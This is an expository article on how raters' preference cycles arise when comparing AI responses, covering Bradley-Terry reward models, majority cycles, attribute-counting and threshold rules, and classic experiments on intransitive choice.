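# Preference cycles from trade-offs between attributes when comparing AI responses

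## Pairwise comparison, scalar rewards and preference cycles

A preference cycle occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method turns those choices into one score per response, but no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

Take the prompt "Why do we have seasons?" and three responses to it. Response A says accurately, in one curt sentence, that the Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year. Response B covers the tilt, the angle of the sunlight, day length and the hemispheres' opposite seasons, but wrongly gives the tilt as 24.3 degrees. Response C uses a lamp and an orange to explain very clearly why slanting light warms the ground less, but it gives no figure for the tilt and leaves out day length and the hemispheres.

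A careful rater comparing A with B notices that they give different figures, looks the number up, and chooses A because B contains a factual error. When the same rater compares B with C, C gives no figure to compare with B's. The rater chooses B because its error is under one degree and C lacks half the explanation. Between C and A, neither response contains an error and neither is complete, but the rater chooses C because it gives some explanation and A gives none. The rater has now preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The rater could defend each choice in a sentence, and would probably not notice the cycle without looking at all three choices together.

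Accuracy, completeness and clarity are *attributes* of the responses. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges, uses the word for characteristics that a judge can assess separately from overall quality.

### From labels to a reward model

For most open-ended tasks, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people find it fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common way to collect them. A labeler reads a prompt with two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Training usually discards how strong the preference was and keeps a binary label, chosen or rejected. "Chosen" only means better than the other response, and both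 may be wrong.

Few developers publish their procedure, but the chipmaker Nvidia did. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released about 40,000 labeled comparisons, each between responses from two different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie and justified their verdicts in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three verdicts that agreed most, but dropped the sample if those three lay more than two points apart.

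The annotators' guidelines do rank the attributes: overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, with length and complexity mostly as tie-breakers. But they define overall helpfulness as a rating that takes account of all the other qualities, so how to weigh a small error against a missing part remains largely up to the annotator. Keywords for correctness appear in 49% of the written justifications, keywords for coherence in about as many, and keywords for length in 31%, which suggests that different attributes come up in different comparisons. These figures are consistent with what the seasons example describes but don't prove it, because keyword counts are crude and the responses themselves differ from prompt to prompt.

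The dataset cannot reveal a cycle because it has only two responses per prompt. Other pipelines have labelers rank several responses at once and then split the ranking into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A ranking puts the responses in order, so the pairs taken from it cannot form a cycle. Neither format can show whether labelers would have produced a cycle if they had compared three responses one pair at a time.

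Developers use the labels to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and returns one number. The standard link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it gives the chance that a rater prefers $A$ as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

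where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$ over the dataset. The comparison enters only through this loss. Once training is over, the network scores each response on its own.

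### From a reward model to a policy

The next step changes the language model itself. In this context it goes by the name of *policy*, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

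KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to gain reward, including reward that reflects flaws in the reward model.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely before training and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the trained policy favours it by about 1.6 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 148 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. Small differences in reward can therefore become very large differences in what the model writes. Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in how the rewards combine people's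 judgments can be amplified in the same way.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, but it still gives each response a single score. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of the reward.

Preference labels are only part of current training. Lambert recounts that developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning with rewards based on answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and that some train several specialised models and merge their skills into one. Cycles are a problem for the part of training where only someone's judgment determines which response is better.

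### Why one score per response excludes a cycle

*Transitivity* is the rule that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A *triad* is a set of three responses to one prompt with all three pairs compared. Without ties, the three comparisons have eight possible outcomes. Six rank the responses, and the other two are *cycles*: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. When many people judge each pair, "preferred" means chosen more than half the time, so *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) represents a cycle as three probabilities that all exceed one half.

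Definitions of a violation vary a little, which affects how many are counted. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) records a violation whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Under this definition, a tie between A and C would also count, although it does not complete a cycle.

The argument against scores takes two lines:

- If a scalar reward model favours A over B and B over C, then $r(A) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(C)$.
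- Hence $r(A) > r(C)$, so the model favours A over C and cannot favour C over A.

Any rule that favours the response with the higher score excludes preference cycles, whether or not it uses the logistic function. Cycles are also impossible when the attributes are scored separately, if a formula then merges those scores into one total per response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) therefore counts ArmoRM, a reward model with several dimensions, among the methods that assume transitivity.

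The Bradley-Terry model in fact rules out more than cycles. Going round a triad, the three differences in reward must sum to zero:

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0$$

In a cycle all three would be positive, which is impossible because they must sum to zero. The zero sum also means that any two of the preferences determine the size of the third. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, their preferences are still transitive, but the model cannot match them. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that preferences can have a cyclic component, meaning that the sum is not zero, without forming a cycle.

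In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent anyone's preferences if they satisfy four axioms, including transitivity. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert treats this theorem as the justification for fitting a scalar reward, and thinks that essentially none of its conditions hold for labelers' preferences. Lambert is more guarded about transitivity, saying only that complex preferences *can* be intransitive, so how often they are still has to be measured.

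### Where an observed cycle comes from

A cycle in the data can come from one rater who judges different pairs by different attributes, from a group of raters who are each consistent but disagree with one another, or from error. A cycle therefore does not necessarily mean that any individual rater has cyclic preferences, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

The rater in the seasons example judged different pairs by different attributes. Raheja and Pochhi give this as their explanation of cycles in human preferences, though they offer no measurements for it. A distinction from *JudgeProfile* makes the mechanism more precise. *Perception* is how a judge compares two responses on each attribute, and *prioritization* is how much each difference counts towards the verdict. The seasons rater's perceptions can stay fixed throughout, with B always the response that has the wrong figure.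 What moves is the weight of that error, which is decisive next to A and negligible next to C. (Shifting weights are not strictly necessary: the mathematician Kenneth May pointed out that simply choosing whichever response wins on more attributes can produce a cycle.)

Stricter guidelines could remove such a cycle by fixing the weights in advance, but someone would then have to decide, for all pairs at once, how large an error must be to outweigh a missing explanation. Anyone who considers the rater's verdicts reasonable would change the model instead. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which can represent a cycle because it takes both responses as input and returns the chance that a rater prefers one to the other.

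Disagreement within a group can produce the same pattern even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three people judge the responses about the seasons. One wants the figure for the tilt and ranks A first, B second because its figure is nearly right, and C last. Another cares about coverage and ranks them B, C, A. The third puts any response with a factual error last and otherwise prefers a clear explanation, which gives C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*, also called a Condorcet cycle.

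More labels would not remove the cycle, only measure the three majorities more precisely. Better instructions would not help either, unless they told two of the three people to care about something else. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a problem in social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They point out that no response in a majority cycle beats all the others, so a method that picks a single best response has to override some majority. A policy can avoid picking one by spreading its probability over several responses. Nash learning uses this idea to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

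Random error can also cause cycles, even without shifting weights or disagreement between raters. Raters get tired, misread, or face two responses so alike that the choice is close to a coin toss. A rater who guessed on all three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Sensible remedies for these cycles are collecting more judgments per pair or discarding unreliable ones.

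*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discards labels that contribute to cycles from the training data of a *model judge*, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. The work started from the hypothesis that low-quality training data makes such judges less transitive. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The procedure then finds groups of responses linked by cycles, ranks the responses in each group by their number of wins, and discards the labels that contradict the ranking. About 80% of the labels remain. Models trained on these labels produced fewer cycles, as expected, but their agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%. This gain is too small to settle whether the discarded labels were mostly mistakes.

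The three sources are hard to tell apart in ordinary preference data because it pools single verdicts from many people. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that when annotators differ, the distribution of their preferences cannot be recovered from pairwise choices alone, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses. Cleaning the data can make the sources even harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues removed samples with large disagreements on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important, but their filter did not distinguish between these two problems.

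## Cycles from counting which response wins on more attributes

A rater who always chooses the response that wins on more attributes can produce a cycle, even without getting tired, misreading anything or changing the weights from pair to pair. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted cycles wherever people judge options by numerous criteria. Since a utility function requires transitivity, May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function, not even one that only ranks the options, could approximate people's actual preferences.

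May borrows from voting theory by treating one person's criteria as voters. That person's preferences then form the kind of majority cycle that Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

### One rater and three attributes

Suppose that a rater scores three responses from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on each attribute:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
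| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity but loses on completeness. B beats C on accuracy and completeness but loses on clarity. C beats A on completeness and clarity but loses on accuracy. The rater chooses whichever response wins on two of the three attributes, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

A weighted sum of the same scores cannot do this. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the weights of accuracy, completeness and clarity, adding up to 1, and let $S$ be the weighted total. The three differences come out as

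$$S(A)-S(B)=1-3w_2,\qquad S(B)-S(C)=1-3w_3,\qquad S(C)-S(A)=1-3w_1$$

A cycle in this direction needs all three to be positive, so every weight must be below one third, but then the weights cannot add up to 1. The reverse cycle fails too, because every weight would have to be above one third. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give totals of 2.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.7 for C, so A ranks first, B second and C third. Equal weights give all three responses a total of 2.

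In every pair, the winner is one point ahead on two attributes and two points behind on the third, so the two responses have the same total score. The rater can pick a winner only by treating a two-point deficit as no worse than a one-point deficit.

*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) classifies this rule as an additive difference rule. A person using such a rule takes the difference on each attribute, converts it into a value with some function $f$, and adds up the values. If $f$ is proportional to the difference, the result is a weighted sum and cycles are impossible. For a rater who counts wins, $f$ is $+1$ for any lead and $-1$ for any deficit, so two leads of one point are worth twice as much as one lead of two points. This non-linearity makes cycles possible. Rules that ignore small differences are also additive difference rules.

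Counting wins can be a sensible way to compare options when information is limited. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe two options ranked on a dozen dimensions that seem equally important and are hard to trade off against one another. Only the order on each dimension is known, not the distance. A labeler who can tell which of two explanations is clearer, but not how much clearer, is in much the same position. If one option is ahead on eleven of the twelve dimensions, it is very tempting to call it the better one. Even requiring eleven wins out of twelve, however, can lead to a cycle once there are at least twelve options.

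Requiring a response to win on more than two thirds of the attributes prevents cycles among three responses. An attribute that ranks the three can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the winners cannot all be ahead on more than two thirds of the attributes. A rater who counts three attributes also cannot produce a cycle if two of them rank the responses identically, because those two decide every pair. A cycle requires attributes that conflict, as when making a response more complete also makes it longer and harder to follow.

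Verdicts alone do not show that a rater is counting attributes. Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* recounts the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of three apartments. A has 40 square metres, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. B has 70 square metres, a view of skyline, lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute. C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. Thoma prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and each preferred apartment wins on two of the three attributes. But she defends the choices by saying that the two advantages outweigh the one disadvantage, which is an appeal to weighing rather than counting.

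Preferences can also cycle when responses do not all supply the same information and a rater gives more weight to the attributes that both responses cover. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and MacPhillamy had people compare options with scores on only two of three dimensions. People gave a dimension more weight when both options had a score on it. Suppose student X has an A in English and a B in mathematics, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in mathematics and a B in history. Anyone who relies mainly on the shared subject prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The rater of the responses about the seasons similarly checked the figure for the tilt when both responses gave one, and cared much less about it when only one did.

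### Three raters and no cyclic person

The columns of the table can also represent raters. If one rater cares only about accuracy, another only about completeness and a third only about clarity, they have the same three rankings that produced the majority cycle over the seasons responses.

A separate reward model for each rater could fit that rater's choices perfectly. If a developer instead pools the labels, and each comes from one of the three raters at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in about two thirds of the labels for that pair.

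Here too, if each rater has a consistent ranking, the three majorities in a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds, however many raters contribute. But a single rater who counts attributes without error would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. The most direct way to tell whether a cycle comes from combining consistent rankings or from individual raters counting attributes is to have the same person label all three pairs.

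It may seem odd that consistent rankings can add up to something cyclic. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, shows that every individual ranking already has a cyclic part. Write $+1$ or $-1$ for whether a rater agrees with each of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. The ranking A, B, C gives $(1, 1, -1)$, which splits into two parts:

$$(1,\,1,\,-1)=\left(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13\right)+\left(\tfrac23,\,\tfrac23,\,-\tfrac43\right)$$

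The first part on the right is cyclic, with the same strength at every step around the cycle. The second, score-like part sums to zero, as differences between scores must, and in a single ranking it is always large enough to prevent a cycle. When people pool their rankings, the cyclic parts and the score-like parts add up separately. For the three rankings above, the cyclic parts add up to $(1, 1, 1)$, while the score-like parts cancel because every response takes each place once. If one response had a much better average rank than the others, the score-like part would remain and the majorities would be transitive.

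### How often random rankings form a cycle

Three raters who rank three responses independently and at random produce a majority cycle once in 18 times. Each has six possible rankings, so there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations. For the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, each preference needs at least two supporters, which makes six supporting votes in all. No ranking can supply more than two. Every rater must therefore supply exactly two, and each must dissent on a different pair. Only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B do that, and the three raters can hold them in six ways. The opposite cycle adds another six:

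$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{6+6}{216} = \frac{1}{18} \approx 5.6\%$$

This rate is far below the 25% for a rater who guesses separately on each pair, because every individual ranking here is transitive. The lower rate also applies to one rater who counts wins on three attributes, if the attributes rank the responses independently and at random.

Adding raters does not make the cycles go away. The chance is 6.9% with five raters and approaches about 8.8% as the number grows. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) traces the calculation to Guilbaud in 1952 and gives a short derivation for an odd number of voters. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to whether the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle means that all three are equal. The expression $\tfrac14(1+m_1m_2+m_1m_3+m_2m_3)$ equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, and by symmetry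 its average is

$$P(\text{cycle})=\tfrac14\big(1+3\,\mathbb{E}[m_1m_2]\big)$$

What remains is the average of $m_1m_2$. In a single random ranking, the answers to "A over B?" and "B over C?" match in two of the six cases and differ in four, so their correlation is $-\tfrac13$. With many raters, the two majority margins behave like normal variables with that correlation, and the average product of their signs is $-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\tfrac13$, or about $-0.216$. Hence

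$$P(\text{cycle})\to\tfrac14-\tfrac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\tfrac13\approx 0.088$$

With an even number of raters, some pairs tie, so there can be no response that beats both of the others even without a full cycle. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) finds that the chance of such a winner is close to its limit for small odd numbers of voters and clearly lower for even ones.

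The 8.8% is only a benchmark, because real raters do not rank at random. If most of them agree on a ranking, a cycle becomes very unlikely. However, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the chance of a paradox rises when every pairwise vote is nearly tied. With three options and margins near zero, the eight possible outcomes become about equally likely, so roughly a quarter of such triads are cyclic. A developer can therefore expect majority cycles mainly among responses that split raters almost evenly, and would have to measure how common such responses are.

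### May's experiment and later tests

May also tested the idea on people. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. A was very intelligent, plain-looking and well off; B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The partners rank in the same order on intelligence, looks and wealth as the responses in the table above do on accuracy, completeness and clarity, respectively.

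Seventeen of the 62 students gave cyclic answers, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as the counting rule predicts. If all 62 had guessed on every pair, they would have produced about as many cycles, 15 or 16 on average, but these would have divided about evenly between the two directions. The chance that 17 cycles produced by guessing would all go the predicted way is about 1 in 130,000. May took the pattern as evidence that these students were following that rule.

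The other 45 students ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. They either gave one attribute priority or traded the attributes off, so at most a minority chose by counting, even with partners designed to encourage it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that the experiment was informal and the choices hypothetical.

The students also answered each pair only once, so some of the cycles could be mistakes. A student who really ranked the partners A, B, C but mistakenly chose C over A would show the predicted cycle, and many students did rank them A, B, C. For such mistakes to explain all 17 cycles, 17 of 38 students with that ranking would have had to make the same one, which is a lot unless many of them found A and C almost equally attractive.

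*Intransitivity of Preferences*, by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), lists May's paper both among the theoretical reasons to expect violations of weak stochastic transitivity and among the experiments that failed to detect a significant one. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if someone chooses A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they also choose A over C more than half the time. One answer per pair cannot show how often a person would make a given choice, so May's data could hardly have settled whether any individual student violated this condition.

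Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, collected repeated choices between potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. Participants rarely displayed cycles. The researchers fitted four transitive models and four that allow intransitive preferences, and all the transitive models explained the choices better overall. This makes it doubtful that people commonly form cycles when they choose partners. The results are weaker evidence about whether anyone counts attributes, because even someone who always chose the partner who won on more of three attributes would produce a cycle in only one triad in 18 if the attributes varied at random.

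Detecting people who choose by counting requires options designed for the purpose. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. A person who counts chooses the lottery more likely to yield the higher prize, however much higher it is. In one set of three lotteries, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9.

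One hundred students went through 11 such triples twice. On the triple just described, 59% gave cyclic answers the first time and 60% the second, far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the other ten, the rate ranged from 4% to 35%. Surprisingly, the most common pattern in the £15, £10 and £27 triple was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the reverse of what counting predicts. Butler and Pogrebna had warned that two tendencies might oppose each other, because people's choices between safe and risky bets are known to favour the reverse cycle.

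*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports a reanalysis of these data with a model that estimates slips separately from real preferences. About 11% of the estimated preference patterns fitted the counting rule, and about 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. Birnbaum then gave 22 people each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

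These experiments make it credible that some people have cyclic preferences over options designed to produce cycles. They suggest that counting which option wins on more attributes is one of several causes, and not the main one for lotteries. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to responses from a language model, because attributes are much easier to compare one by one in prizes and one-line descriptions of partners than in a page of prose.

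### The money pump and the rater

Many economists and philosophers would say that a rater with cyclic preferences has made a mistake. Their best-known argument is the *money pump*, which Edward credits to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns B. They would pay a trader a penny to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for C, and another to exchange C for B. They now own what they started with but are three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the exchanges.

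The economist Gordon Tullock made a more direct objection to May's view in 1964. He argued that a person asked to choose from all three options at once must prefer one of them, say A. This contradicts their statement that they prefer C to A, so he concluded that the cycle could not have been real.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, replies that preference is a relation between two options, and that preferences among three always rest on comparisons of pairs. Someone whose preferences form a cycle may have no favourite among the three and can just pick one. Tullock's argument assumes that a person who picks A from all three would also pick A over C when only those two are on offer. Butler and Pogrebna found that their students' choices systematically departed from this kind of consistency, so it is not safe to assume that people choose this way.

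Baumann also argues that cycles can be rational when a person judges by two or more criteria and at least one is non-linear. Baumann's example is a diner who can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. Each step up tastes clearly better, and the diner hardly notices the extra $2. But the $4 difference between pizza and saltimbocca does matter to the diner, and it outweighs the difference in taste. The diner therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca.

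Baumann accepts that a cycle would be irrational if taste were the only criterion. The defence also excludes arguments in which the criteria or their importance change from pair to pair, since it is then unsurprising that transitivity fails. It covers a rater who counts attributes, because that rater applies one rule throughout, but it may not cover the rater in the seasons example, whose weights shifted from pair to pair.

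Baumann replies to the money pump argument that a rational person would see what was happening and refuse to trade. This seems right, but it means that the person must at some point stop acting on their pairwise preferences. Baumann also says that the argument wrongly assumes that cyclic preferences are avoidable. A rater with scores like those in the table could avoid them by using fixed weights and adding up the weighted scores. This second reply is stronger if the rater can only compare responses and has no meaningful scores to add, which is Baumann's view of value in general.

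Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend the counting rule on more practical grounds. They liken it to rounding in arithmetic, a shortcut that is reasonable when the effort it saves outweighs the occasional error. In their view, the underlying preferences may well be transitive, and the cycle may arise only because the shortcut reverses the order of options that are nearly equal in value. The table fits this description, since equal weights give A, B and C the same total. Someone who accepts this explanation can replace the cycle with a tie and lose little. For majority cycles, they instead doubt that a group has preferences at all, and observe that people do not usually call majority voting irrational even though it can produce cycles.

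The money pump argument hardly applies to labelers. A labeler never owns a response, never pays to exchange one for another, and usually sees a given pair once. A labeler loses nothing by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, so the argument gives no reason to think that any of the three labels is wrong or to delete any of them from the data.

A cycle causes problems for anyone who has to act on the labels. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that when people choose by successive comparisons and drop each loser, the order of the comparisons can determine the outcome. Suppose a developer uses such a knockout to find the best of the three responses. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. The response that enters last always wins, whatever its merits. The nearest thing to a money pump would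 be a developer who repeatedly trains a model towards whichever response beats the one it currently tends to give. The model could go from A to C to B and back to A, and the developer would pay for the computation each time.

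## Cycles from ignoring small differences

Counting which response wins on more attributes can produce a cycle only if there are at least three attributes. Two are enough for a rater who goes by the more important attribute but ignores small differences on it. Tversky showed this with three options whose scores are multiples of some small amount $\varepsilon$:

| Option | Dimension I | Dimension II |
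|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $6\varepsilon$ |
| $y$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $4\varepsilon$ |
| $z$ | $4\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ |

The options could be job applicants, with intelligence as dimension I and experience as dimension II. An employer chooses the more intelligent of two applicants if they differ in intelligence by more than $\varepsilon$, and otherwise the more experienced one. Applicants $x$ and $y$ differ in intelligence by only $\varepsilon$, so the employer chooses $x$, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer chooses $y$ over $z$. But $z$ exceeds $x$ in intelligence by $2\varepsilon$, so the employer chooses $z$ over $x$, which completes the cycle.

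This rule is a *lexicographic semiorder*. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) compares a lexicographic order to alphabetizing, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In a semiorder, a small difference counts as no difference. Neither part produces a cycle on its own. An employer who put intelligence first and had no threshold would rank the applicants $z$, $y$, $x$. An employer who had the threshold but ignored experience would treat $x$ and $y$ as tied, and $y$ and $z$ as tied, but prefer $z$ to $x$. The cycle appears when experience breaks the two ties.

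The same numbers work for responses if dimension I is accuracy and dimension II is helpfulness. Suppose the prompt asks for a weekend itinerary in Rome, and $\varepsilon$ corresponds to one wrong opening time. Response X plans the weekend hour by hour but gets two opening times wrong. Response Y suggests something for each morning and afternoon and gets one wrong. Response Z only names a few sights, but all its opening times are right. The rater's rule is to prefer the more accurate response or, if the two are about equally accurate, the more helpful one. A difference of one wrong opening time seems too small to matter, so the rater prefers X to Y and Y to Z. A difference of two matters, so the rater prefers Z to X. The rater followed the rule each time, but the preferences form a cycle because "about equally accurate" is not transitive.

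Ignoring small differences is often sensible. Tversky's employer knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable, so he or she might disregard a difference of less than three IQ points. Raters have a similar reason to distrust slight differences between responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged some pairs of responses twice. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. However, they judged the responses overall rather than on a single attribute, and with only 75 repeated comparisons, the difference between these rates could be due to chance.

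### Guideline clauses that create a threshold

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, includes an instruction of this kind, which labelers received for the final evaluations. In most cases, they had to rate the more truthful and harmless output higher. But they had to favor the other output if it was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", unless the task was in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice.

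For the itineraries, the exception favours X over Y because X is much more helpful and has only one more wrong opening time. It favours Y over Z for the same reason. X is also much more helpful than Z, but if two wrong opening times make it more than slightly less truthful, the exception does not apply and Z wins. This is the same cycle that a lexicographic semiorder produces, although the exception is not exactly one because it also requires a large lead in helpfulness.

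OpenAI's data could not contain such a cycle, because labelers ranked all the outputs for a prompt from best to worst. Any ranking of X, Y and Z departs from the clause on at least one pair. OpenAI also instructed labelers to use their best judgment, so they may not have applied the clause strictly. The clause did not apply to the training labels, for which OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness first.

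Near the bottom of their list of criteria, the Nvidia guidelines that Wang and colleagues published have a rule that labelers who consider two responses tied should "slightly prefer the shorter one". If three responses increase in length and each is a little better than the one before, a labeler who cannot tell neighbours apart in quality will prefer the short response to the medium one and the medium to the long. The same labeler may see clearly that the long response is better than the short one and prefer it, which completes a cycle.

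Letting raters declare a tie removes the cycle, but a scalar reward model still cannot match the judgments exactly. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) used a model judge to compare answers to legal questions. Its prompt lists criteria in order of importance, starting with factual correctness, but tells the judge to return a tie if neither answer is meaningfully better. Given three Tversky-style options, a judge that treated every small difference as a tie would report two ties and one preference instead of a cycle. The two ties would require all three scores to be equal, which would contradict the preference.

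A developer could instead ask raters to sort responses into fixed bands, such as "no errors", "minor errors" and "serious errors", and then use helpfulness only to compare responses in the same band. Being in the same band is a transitive relation, so this rule always gives a ranking. Here it would rank Z first, then X, then Y. The drawback is that one wrong opening time decides between Y and Z but is ignored between X and Y.

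### Choosing between gambles

To find out whether people ever choose in this way, Tversky designed five gambles, each with some chance of winning a prize and otherwise paying nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

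Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences and choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in all. Other gambles were mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember, and the students played some of their chosen gambles for real money.

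Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. The violations were statistically significant for five of the six students. Tversky argued that random choices would have produced violations in both directions about equally often, but later reanalyses differ on how much of the pattern could be due to noise.

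Another test rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one student. In an interview, one participant described almost exactly this rule, saying they chose the higher payoff when the difference between the gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the participant did not think so but was not sure.

Because Tversky screened his participants, these results cannot show how common such cycles are. He was asking only whether anyone could be made to produce them reliably. Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the same gambles to 417 students without screening them, and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. By a criterion modelled on Tversky's, fewer than 10% of either group had cyclic preferences, compared with about a third of participants in several earlier replications. Most students preferred the gamble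 with the better chance of winning.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez had stated the probabilities as numbers, which makes a small difference harder to overlook. In a further experiment they used pie charts, and cycles were slightly more common when the charts appeared without numbers, but still rare. Raters of AI responses rarely have numbers for accuracy or helpfulness, so their task is more like judging the charts without numbers. The experiment gives little reason to expect that the lack of numbers will make cycles common.

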